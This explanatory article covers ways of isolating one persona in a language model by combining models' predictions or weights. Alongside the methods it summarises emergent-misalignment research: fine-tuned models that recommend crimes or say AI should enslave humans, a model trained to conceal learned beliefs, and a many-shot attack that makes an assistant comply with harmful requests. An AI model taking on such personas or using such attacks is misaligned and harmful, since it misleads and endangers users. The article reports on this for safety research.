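# Isolating One Persona in a Language Model by Combining Predictions or Weights

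## What does it mean to isolate one persona in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. To continue all of that well, it has to write like many different people. Depending on the preceding text, it can produce a physicist's lecture or a forum troll's insult. A persona is a character the model writes as, with stable traits, manner and aims. Further training makes one persona the default, usually a polite and helpful assistant.

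Isolating a persona means making a language model write only as that character while keeping its knowledge and abilities. Developers usually try to do this with more training, but other methods require less computation. Some add and subtract the scores that several models, or one model under several prompts, give each possible next word. Others add and subtract the changes that training made to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

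### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose the text so far is a customer's complaint about a late parcel, followed by "I am", and only three continuations are possible. "Sorry" has a logit of 5, "afraid" 4 and "bored" 1. Softmax converts these logits to probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 percent. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. A gap of 1 always makes the token with the higher logit about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

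A base model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the opening of a story in which Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he is secretly pursuing himself, the model finished the story with a lukewarm reference. Writing that ending well requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. No one deliberately taught the model to represent such things, but its training text is full of people with motives, and tracking motives helps it predict that text.

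A base model can serve as a crude assistant by writing the next turn in a dialogue that ends with the user's question. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 version that placed fourteen sample conversations before the question, all with a helpful assistant, which made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

Fine-tuning makes the effect permanent by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand customer questions with courteous answers. Each example shifts the weights so that similar answers get higher logits. Post-training is the whole series of such stages between a base model and a finished product.

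Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many researchers keep the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small, low-rank weight change. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 adapter for it consists of a 4,096-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-4,096 matrix, whose product is added to the original. Together, these two matrices hold about 262,000 numbers, less than 2 percent as many as the original. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used rank-32 adapters to make four openly downloadable models give subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice.

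### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named and more fully stated an idea that, as they stress, others had already proposed. Pre-training, the first stage, teaches a model a distribution over personas. Each post-training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, shifting the distribution toward characters who would plausibly have given the example's answer. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again. To predict what the finished model will do, one asks what the assistant character would do.

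A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose the model starts with a 98 percent share for a conscientious assistant and 2 percent for a saboteur. The conscientious assistant would slip an unrequested security hole into a program in one of every thousand tasks, and the saboteur would do so in half of them. A single training example containing such a hole multiplies the two shares by 0.001 and 0.5. After rescaling, the saboteur holds about 91 percent. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues think that a strict reading of fine-tuning as Bayesian updating goes too far. But the calculation does show how training on code could change a model's whole character, and that a persona that starts with some share never reaches exactly zero.

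The best-known evidence for this comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes and didn't disclose them to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also recommended crimes, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AI should enslave humans in reply to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow fine-tuning.

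The persona account can be criticised for explaining this result only after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so the account would have fitted a model that merely became sloppy just as well. The control experiments help answer this objection. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, Betley and colleagues did not find similar misbehaviour. The code was the same, but it implied something different about whoever wrote it. Marks and colleagues describe a case without malice that a general decline in quality would not explain. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and put the number of US states at 38.

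Other evidence comes from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If post-training selects a persona rather than building one, the base model should already contain traces of the relevant characters. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from its training. For each of four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour), they had the model write with and without the trait and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases. This difference gives a direction, and adding it to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pre-training, although the one for humour was weak even at the end. Directions from early snapshots still worked on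 the finished chat model. Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, weakened them most but did not erase them.

This is good support for the premise, within limits. Changing a model's activations directly is a stronger intervention than anything a user can type, so the experiment shows that the model can still produce an evil character, but it doesn't show that an ordinary conversation would ever bring one out. The experiment also covers only four traits, and a whole character involves much more than that.

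Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. At one end of their range of views, the network resembles an operating system that runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters inside it. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask. An intermediate view is that post-training may build a simple router, which switches between personas to serve a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping the user engaged.

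One of their experiments is relevant here but inconclusive. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user promises an agreeable task if a coin lands heads and an abhorrent one if it lands tails, and had the model complete the user's sentence about how the coin fell. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave roughly even odds. So the assistant's preferences affect text that is not in the assistant's voice, which is hard to explain if the model is purely a predictor of text. A hidden agent would explain it, but so would the assistant's traits leaking into everything the model writes.

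The answer matters to anyone trying to isolate a persona by arithmetic, because subtracting one character from another can only change what differs between them. An aim that belongs to none of the characters would probably cancel out in the subtraction and so stay in the model.

### Why fine-tuning leaves other characters available

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o when it became misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many components, called features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pre-training data and compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of the 2.1 million features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. In ordinary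 documents it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour.

Fine-tuning probably drew on a persona the model had already learned, since its training text included many villains and writing as one was an easy way to reproduce the bad advice. Vetter and colleagues found the same pattern in their four models, where harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak characters and sarcasm and weakened features for the assistant's identity. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on bad medical advice, artificially strengthening a single feature tied to claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 percent.

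Reversing the misalignment also took little training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, and about 120 examples were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5 percent. But it improved the model's general behavior more than its coding, and the model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

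A residual persona is a character that a model can still produce after being fine-tuned toward a different one. In a model with residual personas, the assistant is the foremost of many characters, which *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls a "privileged persona". Prompts can bring out the others. One known attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute its success to the examples giving the model overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

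However, fine-tuning can change the personas themselves, not just which one is dominant. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent a newly dominant persona will be. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times per persona. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19 to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after training on secure code. Across four model families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, so the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning is unlikely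 to contain only one persona.

### Where arithmetic can act

The first place to apply a correction is the output. In the parcel example, subtracting 2 from the logit of "bored" cuts its probability from about 1.3 percent to 0.2 percent and raises the probabilities of the other two words. Nobody could choose such corrections by hand for many thousands of tokens at every step. They can instead be computed from the logits of a second model that writes as the unwanted character, or of the same model prompted to do so, because those logits show which words the character favours. The main model's weights don't change, so the correction lasts only while it is being applied, and each token requires at least one extra run of a model.

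The second place to isolate a persona is in the weights. Subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards gives a task vector, a list with one number for every weight. If fine-tuning on rude replies moved a certain weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the entry is 0.04, and subtracting that from the original weight gives 0.26. A LoRA adapter already stores the change from fine-tuning, so it doesn't have to be calculated. The result is a single ordinary model that takes no extra compute to run. Its output is harder to predict, because a weight affects the output only through many layers of further computation, and subtracting the task vector may not reverse the behaviour.

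Researchers can also add and subtract activations, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. This related technique is called steering, and much of the evidence about how models represent personas comes from it.

### Four tests of isolation

Whichever place the arithmetic acts on, four conditions together would justify calling a persona isolated:

1. The wanted persona appears, including on subjects that played no part in producing it.
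2. Unwanted personas do not appear.
3. The model keeps its abilities.
4. All of this continues to hold under pressure.

A method can meet one condition by failing another. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) illustrates this with a persona that has a high or low appetite for risk. When the model plays this persona, the appetite for risk should affect which of two sales regions it takes on, but not which colour of phone case it uses. A model that ignored the persona would also give stable answers about phone cases, so their stability is evidence of selective control only if the sales decision changes with the appetite for risk.

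Abilities need equally careful measurement. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked a set of persona directions in the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model throughout harmful fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also did not learn the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A general knowledge test can miss losses in other abilities. Costa and Vicente detected no significant drop on MMLU, a standard exam in 57 subjects, in the models whose role-play had become coarse and erratic.

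One form of pressure is an adversarial prompt, an input written to make a model show behaviour its developers tried to prevent. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature responds strongly to adversarial prompts that ask the model to take on a character. Milder changes to a prompt can also bring out misaligned behaviour. When Betley and colleagues required their insecure-code models to answer the usual questions as Python strings, every model gave misaligned answers more often, including models that had seemed unaffected before. A persona that doesn't appear in answers to ordinary questions may therefore be only suppressed, meaning that it is rare in the output, rather than removed, meaning that the model could not produce it again without new training.

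## How does subtracting one model's predictions from another's change who is speaking?

Two language models that read the same text usually give somewhat different scores, called logits, to each possible next token. If one model writes as the wanted persona and the other does not, subtracting the second model's logits from the first's shows which tokens are typical of that persona. Adding a multiple of these differences to the logits before drawing each token makes the persona more pronounced. The two models need the same vocabulary so that their logits line up token by token.

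### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used this idea to stop GPT-2 Large, an early base model from OpenAI, from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human raters had marked as toxic, and another on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked. The first copy served as the anti-expert and the second as the expert. For each new token, the method computes

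new logits = z + b × (z of the expert − z of the anti-expert)

z stands for a model's logits, the plain z is the original GPT-2's, and b is the contrast strength. After softmax, the formula multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power b, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At b = 2, the value used in the toxicity experiments, a token four times as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert has its probability multiplied by 16 before rescaling.

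The toxic copy of GPT-2 is an anti-persona, a model that represents the character to avoid, although a toxic commenter is a rather thin character. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 short continuations of each. The original GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52 percent of the prompts, and the three-model combination did so for about 13 percent. Human raters found the combination's text about as fluent as GPT-2's. The method matched the strongest earlier one even when the anti-persona was trained on only around 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics processor.

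The expert and anti-expert can be smaller than the model they correct, a possibility that proxy tuning later developed.

### Contrastive decoding

The name "contrastive decoding" comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, who were trying to improve the quality of text and had no particular character in mind. Their anti-expert was simply a weak model. Large models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off the subject, and small models do so more often, so subtracting a small model's scores should penalise those habits. They paired OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, with a sibling about a hundred times smaller, and searched for the continuation with the highest total of

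log p(token under the expert) − log p(token under the anti-expert)

In one example, the large model gives a high probability to repeating "Honolulu" and "Hawaii", which the text has already mentioned. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but it scores by far the highest on the difference between the two models because the small model gives it a much lower probability. Human evaluators comparing passages for coherence chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most probable tokens.

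Later work mostly uses a form that keeps some of the expert's own judgement. For a fine-tuned model and the base model it came from, the score is

(1 + b) × log p_tuned − b × log p_base

This equals log p_tuned + b × (log p_tuned − log p_base), which adds b more copies of the change that fine-tuning made to each token's score. At b = 0 the result is the fine-tuned model. As b grows, the ranking of tokens approaches the one given by Li and colleagues' plain difference. Using logits instead of log-probabilities gives the same result, because for any one model the two differ by the same amount for every token, and such a shift doesn't change the softmax.

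Researchers have arrived at this formula several times. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) trace it through image generation, where it is called classifier-free guidance, and through methods that keep a model's answers faithful to a supplied document. They attribute the (1 + b) structure to one of those document methods, but *DExperts* already contains it in a variant that uses the original GPT-2 as the expert.

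### The log-ratio as evidence about the writer

Subtracting the base model's log-probability for a token from the tuned model's gives the logarithm of the ratio p_tuned / p_base. Suppose someone reads a text token by token to work out which of the two models wrote it. By Bayes' rule, each token multiplies the odds in favour of the tuned model by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-ratio is the evidence each token adds. Contrastive decoding favours the tokens that would most strongly suggest to this reader that the tuned model is writing.

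The persona selection model allows a more specific reading. Treat the base model as a mixture of personas, each with some share, and suppose that fine-tuning picked out exactly one of them. Then Bayes' rule gives

p_tuned(token) / p_base(token) = the persona's share after the token / its share before

If the persona has a 10 percent share, a next token with a ratio of 2.5 raises that share to 25 percent, and one with a ratio of 0.4 lowers it to 4 percent. Subtracting the base model's predictions therefore favours what is distinctive about the persona and gives no extra weight to what it has in common with other speakers. At high contrast strengths, the output would probably exaggerate the persona's distinctive traits.

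In the table's example, a user asks for help with an essay, and three tokens could begin the reply. At b = 1, each token's new probability is proportional to p_tuned² / p_base. That ratio is 0.25 / 0.2 = 1.25 for "Certainly", 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.08 for "No". Dividing each by their total of 1.63 gives the new probabilities in the fifth column.

| Token | Tuned model | Base model | Ratio | Result at b = 1 | Result with the rare token |
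|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| "Yes" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| "No" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Stray code fragment | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | – | 0.38 |

The probability of the polite opening, "Certainly", rises from one half to more than three quarters, and the refusal nearly disappears. "Yes" becomes less likely even though both models assign it the same probability, because the probabilities must sum to one and "Certainly" now has a larger share.

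### The plausibility constraint

The last row of the table shows that the formula can fail by favoring a reply to which both models give a low probability. The tuned model would write the code fragment about once in a thousand replies and the base model once in a million, a ratio of 1,000. The fragment's weight is 0.001 squared divided by 0.000001, which is 1, or 38 percent of the total. At b = 2, its share would be 99.7 percent.

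A ratio of 1,000 is hard to believe as evidence about the persona. If the persona made up 10 percent of the base model's mixture, the base model would give every token at least a tenth of the probability that the persona gives it, so no ratio could exceed 10. A much larger ratio means either that the persona was very rare in the base model or that the mixture description doesn't hold, for instance because one of the two tiny probabilities is badly estimated. Li and colleagues found a real case in the Honolulu passage, where the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in a hundred trillion. Ranked by the difference alone, the token scored higher than every sensible word.

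Their remedy, the plausibility constraint, discards unlikely tokens before making the comparison. A token stays in the running only if

p_tuned(token) ≥ a × p_tuned(most probable token)

with a usually set to 0.1. In the example the most probable token has 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.05. The code fragment drops out and the other three tokens return to 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. In logits, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes the rule, a token has to come within about 2.3 of the highest logit. *DExperts* has a similar safeguard and considers only the tokens that make up the top 90 percent of the original model's probability.

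The constraint also fixes an opposite problem with the plain difference. The word "unicorn" is two tokens, and once the first has appeared, the large and the small model both give the second a probability of about 0.99. Their difference is almost zero, so an absurd continuation with a larger difference would be chosen instead. The constraint rules out every token except the correct one.

The cutoff depends only on the tuned model's probabilities, which limits what contrast can achieve. If a persona's typical words fall below the cutoff, no contrast strength will bring them back. Unwanted words above the cutoff can still be chosen, though subtraction can make them rare.

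### What remains after subtracting the base model

If fine-tuning changed only the persona, the subtraction would amplify only the persona. Two studies from 2026 show how much else it picks up.

Brzozowski and colleagues used contrastive decoding to find out what a model had been taught. They worked with five sets of invented facts, on subjects including cake baking and Roman concrete, and four instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Each of the 20 combinations had its own LoRA adapter, trained on synthetic documents that presented the invented facts as true. One set of documents, for example, claimed that an advisory committee had voted 12–0 for a drug against the nerve disease ALS. They then subtracted the predictions of the same model without the adapter. Because that model was already an assistant, the subtraction cancelled most of the assistant's character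 along with its general knowledge.

They removed the formatting that marks a conversation and started each text with nothing or a single word such as "The" or "In". At b = 1 and a = 0.1, they drew 50 texts per combination. A language model summarised the texts, and a grader scored how well the summary matched the invented facts on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the average was 4 or higher. A competing method that reads the models' activations averaged 2.4 and usually identified only the subject.

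Subtracting the original model's predictions raised the average score from 3.7 to 4.3 for the smallest Gemma model, compared with sampling from the fine-tuned model alone. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from 1.8 to 3.5. The Qwen model had many other ways to continue a text that begins with "The", and the subtraction made those less likely.

The texts also featured Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a character nobody had meant to teach the model. She appeared in texts on all five subjects, as a pastry researcher, a neurologist, a software executive, a political scientist and a materials chemist, and often as the supposed author. Claude Sonnet had repeatedly used this invented character when generating the training documents. She was in 56 percent of the documents about the drug and in 48 percent of the texts that contrastive decoding produced on that subject. Only 0.5 percent of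 the cake documents mention her, but 49 percent of the corresponding texts do, and Brzozowski and colleagues don't explain the difference. Using the same subtraction to strengthen one persona could also bring out another that was included in the training data by accident.

Their tests of different settings also show that a plausibility constraint that works for one model may fail on another, even when both have learned the same thing. With the small Gemma model at b = 10, the score was 2.8 without the constraint and 4.5 with a = 0.1. With the large Qwen model, a stricter cutoff of a = 0.5 kept every score below 2 because it discarded the tokens that carried the taught material. That model did best at b = 2 with no constraint.

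The second study is closer to isolating an assistant. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, started from the common practice of training a student model on a teacher model's answers. Those answers mix the teacher's knowledge with its way of responding, and earlier research suggests that the student cannot absorb much of the knowledge from them. They therefore subtracted the base model's predictions from the finished teacher's as it wrote, to keep the way of responding and suppress the rest. They used the plain difference with the plausibility constraint.

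Three teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families each answered 250,333 real user requests, once normally and once with contrast. Ichinose and colleagues then trained three student models on each set of answers, giving nine teacher-student pairs. On WildBench, which scores replies to difficult requests from real users, the students trained on contrastive answers did better in all nine pairs, by about 3.6 points on average. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo, their win rate was higher in all nine, by about 5 points. The advantage held in eight of the nine pairs after a correction for judges' tendency to favour long replies. On MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 conversations, the students showed no consistent gain.

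A separate judge gave the contrastive answers about the same quality scores as the ordinary ones. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that the students improved because the contrast had isolated the ability to follow instructions. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A score from 1 to 10 could miss differences in layout, tone or thoroughness that students learn and other judges reward, and the researchers did not directly measure how much factual knowledge the contrast removed. The experiment does show that subtracting a base model's predictions from those of the finished assistant leaves enough of the assistant's manner for another model to learn from. The researchers did not test whether the answers became less harmful.

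They also offer a mathematical reason to expect that more than the manner comes through. When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly,

log p_tuned − log p_base ≈ (change in weights) · (gradient of log p_base)

The gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the token's log-probability. The dot product multiplies each weight's change by its effect and adds up the results. The sum includes every weight that fine-tuning changed, so it doesn't separate the changes that made the assistant polite from those that taught it a fact or a formatting habit.

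In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found such side effects even in text unrelated to the training. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on ordinary web pages and recorded which tokens fine-tuning had boosted most. One model had learned false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code. Its most boosted tokens included baking and programming words, as expected, but also a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. Another model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, had learned 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards and was then trained to conceal them. Its most boosted tokens still pointed to at least a third of those beliefs. For example, "chocolate" was among the tokens because the model had learned that recipes score better with chocolate in them.

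Subtracting a base model's predictions amplifies everything that fine-tuning changed, including the probability of characters other than the intended persona. A residual persona that fine-tuning made less likely, as assistant training usually does with villains, becomes rarer still, but one whose share rose even a little becomes more common. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.005 under the base model and 0.02 under the tuned one. At b = 1, its weight before rescaling is 0.08, four times its probability under the tuned model. If a model became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, applying the formula would probably make the misalignment worse.

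Some researchers want that effect. Brzozowski and colleagues describe 2025 work by Aranguri and McGrath that used the formula, under the name model diff amplification, to make rare harmful replies frequent enough to find in testing. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also has a section on the technique, under the heading of changes during training. The technique can purify an assistant, as a developer might hope, or expose its worst behaviour, as an auditor might want, depending on what the fine-tuning taught.

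### Subtracting an anti-persona instead

The alternative is to subtract a model trained to be the unwanted character. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) does this for models that write protein sequences. It starts from the ordinary model's logits and adds a multiple of the difference between those logits and the logits of a model fine-tuned on toxic proteins. The formula is nearly the same as the one for subtracting a base model, but it moves the output away from what the toxic fine-tuning taught instead of exaggerating what a desired fine-tuning taught.

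Subtracting an anti-persona has a much more specific target than subtracting a base model, because the anti-persona gives high scores to a particular villain's words. A base model can write as nearly anyone, so subtracting it doesn't suppress that villain in particular. But an anti-persona, like a base model, differs from the assistant in more than character. The toxic copy of GPT-2 had also learned to write like someone commenting under an article, so subtracting it alone penalises that style too.

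Liu and colleagues measured the non-toxic expert's effect by replacing it with the original GPT-2. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation rose from 13 to 19 percent, but text quality suffered more. The text was more repetitive, and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a larger model rates the text, was 52, compared with 32 with both experts and 25 for the original GPT-2. Both experts had learned from the same kind of comments, so subtracting the toxic expert's predictions from the non-toxic expert's cancelled out most of the commenting style. For persona work, this suggests training the wanted and unwanted characters on the same questions, in the same format, so that they differ in little besides character.

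In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a much more discouraging result. Their expert was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, and their anti-persona was an existing version of it, fine-tuned to stop refusing requests. They also instructed the anti-persona to be dishonest and to ignore legal and moral limits, which combines training with the contrast between prompts that the next section covers. Subtraction at full strength reduced harmful replies from 12.3 to 6.6 percent. But on questions the assistant had already answered safely, its win rate against GPT-4o, the measure of reply quality, fell from 64.5 percent to almost zero.

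Much of this damage probably comes from the formula they used, which was

new logits = z of the expert − b × z of the anti-persona

Hu and colleagues' formula lacks the additional b × z term for the expert that the (1 + b) form includes. On a harmless question the two models mostly agree, so at b = 1 their logits mostly cancel. If both models give three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this formula gives each token one third, whereas the (1 + b) form returns the original probabilities. At b = 0.5 it halves the gaps between those logits, which is enough to make poor choices much more common. Hu and colleagues also describe no plausibility constraint to limit the harm. Their experiment is a good warning about this formula, but it is weak evidence of how much subtracting a trained anti-persona must harm the output.

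They avoided most of the loss without changing the formula. A separate model checks the reply as it is written, and when it detects something harmful, the software deletes the last 40 tokens and rewrites them with the subtraction switched on. At full strength, this reduced harmful replies to 4.6 percent while quality stayed at about 50, compared with 58 when the rewriting used no subtraction. The protection then depends on the checking model, because the subtraction never starts if a prompt causes that model to miss harmful text.

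Another approach is to train the anti-expert so that subtracting it affects only the unwanted material. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget material, describes an assistant model that is trained to memorise the unwanted material and to give all tokens equal scores on everything that should stay. Subtracting equal scores shifts every logit by the same amount, which leaves the main model's probabilities after softmax unchanged. An anti-persona trained this way would give high scores to the villain's words in situations where the villain might appear and equal scores to all tokens elsewhere. It would be harder to build than a forgetting model, since a character can appear in any conversation and there is no fixed list of texts to memorise.

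Even a well-made anti-persona only specifies what to avoid. Liu and colleagues tried to get positive continuations from prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations had been negative. Subtracting a model trained on negative film reviews, with GPT-2 as the expert, produced positive text 4 percent of the time. Using an expert trained on positive reviews instead, with a somewhat higher contrast strength, raised that to 36 percent. When a prompt strongly favours one persona, subtracting that persona mostly leaves similar ones, so the wanted persona has to come from an expert that can write as it.

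## Can a model be contrasted with its own other characters?

Both sets of logits in a contrast can come from the same model. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, text that the developer places before the conversation to describe who the model should write as. Running one model under two system prompts gives two characters. The run with the wanted character's prompt is the expert, and the other is the anti-expert.

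Prompting a model to play the unwanted character takes much less work than training an anti-persona, because choosing a different character only means rewriting a few sentences. It also avoids some side effects of fine-tuning. Both runs use the same weights, so the facts and accidental habits the model learned in training mostly cancel, leaving the effect of the changed prompt. That effect can include changes in the reply's length, for example, as well as its character.

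The idea is older than its use for personas. According to *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2023), Schick, Udupa and Schütze made text less toxic in 2021 by contrasting the ordinary input with one written to bring out toxic text. Yona and colleagues used a similar contrast to find hidden biases. They gave a model two versions of a sentence about a software developer who failed a job interview, each with a different name, and favoured continuations that were more likely with one name than the other. With ordinary decoding, Google's Flan-T5 gave similar reasons for the failure whether the man had a common American name or a common Egyptian one. When they used the contrast, one of the common reasons for the Egyptian names was that the man's accent made him seem like an immigrant.

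Their formula multiplies a token's probability by exp(b × (p₁ − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities under the two inputs. If a token is very rare under both inputs, its probability barely changes, so the formula doesn't need a plausibility constraint. The persona methods below use differences between logits instead.

### System prompt strength

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, wanted to make models better at playing characters unlike an assistant. In their opening example, a model playing a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. Their method computes

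new logits = z(persona prompt) + b × (z(persona prompt) − z(default prompt))

The default prompt is generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The number b is called the system prompt strength, and at b = 0 the model follows the persona prompt as usual.

Suppose the child's answer could begin in three ways, with invented probabilities. Under the persona prompt, the exact temperature has a probability of 0.70, "really hot" 0.20 and "I don't know" 0.10. Under the default prompt, they have 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. The persona prompt makes "really hot" twenty times as likely as the default prompt does, but the assistant's usual answer, the exact temperature, is still more likely. The contrast applies the persona prompt's effect a second time. At b = 1, each answer's weight is the square of its probability under the persona prompt divided by its probability under the default prompt. After rescaling,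 the exact temperature drops to 11 percent and "really hot" rises to 84 percent.

The developer can also replace the default prompt with an explicit negative prompt that describes the behaviour to suppress, such as being overly helpful. Subtracting the default assistant moves the output away from everything typical of an assistant, including the willingness to answer questions that the new character should answer. In a test of whether the model kept to an assigned subject, explicit negative prompts preserved more of that willingness.

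Each token requires two runs of the model, which roughly doubles the computation. But only one set of weights has to be in memory, whereas *DExperts* needs three models.

Dong and colleagues had five models answer school maths problems while playing either a student who is good at maths or one who is bad at it, and measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Weak student, b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | Strong student, b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
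|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | 46.5 | 30 | 91 | 89.5 | 83 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91 | 31.5 | 11 | 92.5 | 90 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95 | 96.5 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19 | 13 | 10.5 | 89 | 88 | 81.5 |

The instruction to be weak, on its own, barely lowered the Qwen models' accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model got 91 percent right as the weak student and 92.5 percent as the strong one. At b = 2, the weak student's score fell to 11 percent. The prompt alone had a much larger effect on Olmo, lowering its weak student's score to 19 percent.

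With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strong student's score fell from 92.5 percent to 90 percent at b = 1 and to 75.5 percent at b = 2. The strong-student and helpful-assistant prompts mostly favor the same right answer, so the subtraction gives that answer little support and exaggerates small differences between the two prompts' predictions, tripling them at b = 2. Some of the weak student's errors may therefore come from general damage to the model's reasoning. The results at b = 1 are better evidence of a persona, because the two students differ by 58.5 points while the strong one has lost only 2.5.

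Even then, a low score is a crude measure of how well a model imitates a struggling student. Real students make characteristic mistakes, such as adding the denominators of two fractions, and still get easy questions right. The accuracy figures don't distinguish those mistakes from random wrong numbers. They are therefore stronger evidence that contrast can overcome the assistant's habit of answering correctly than that it can simulate a student for tutoring, which requires believable errors.

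In another test, Dong and colleagues had the models write essays as people aged 6 to 25. They compared each essay's Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the US school year needed to read it, with a target for that age. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error fell from 3.4 grades to 1.8 at b = 2, and the other four models also improved. The results varied widely between characters. With a simple prompt for a six-year-old, the text went from grade 8.2 to 6.6, still far above the target of 2. The middle-school student's text went from 12.9 to 6.9, close to the target of 7. Two versions of the eighteen-year-old, with a target of 12, ended at 12.2 and 9.1. The same contrast strength was too weak for one character and too strong for another, so a developer would have to tune it separately for each.

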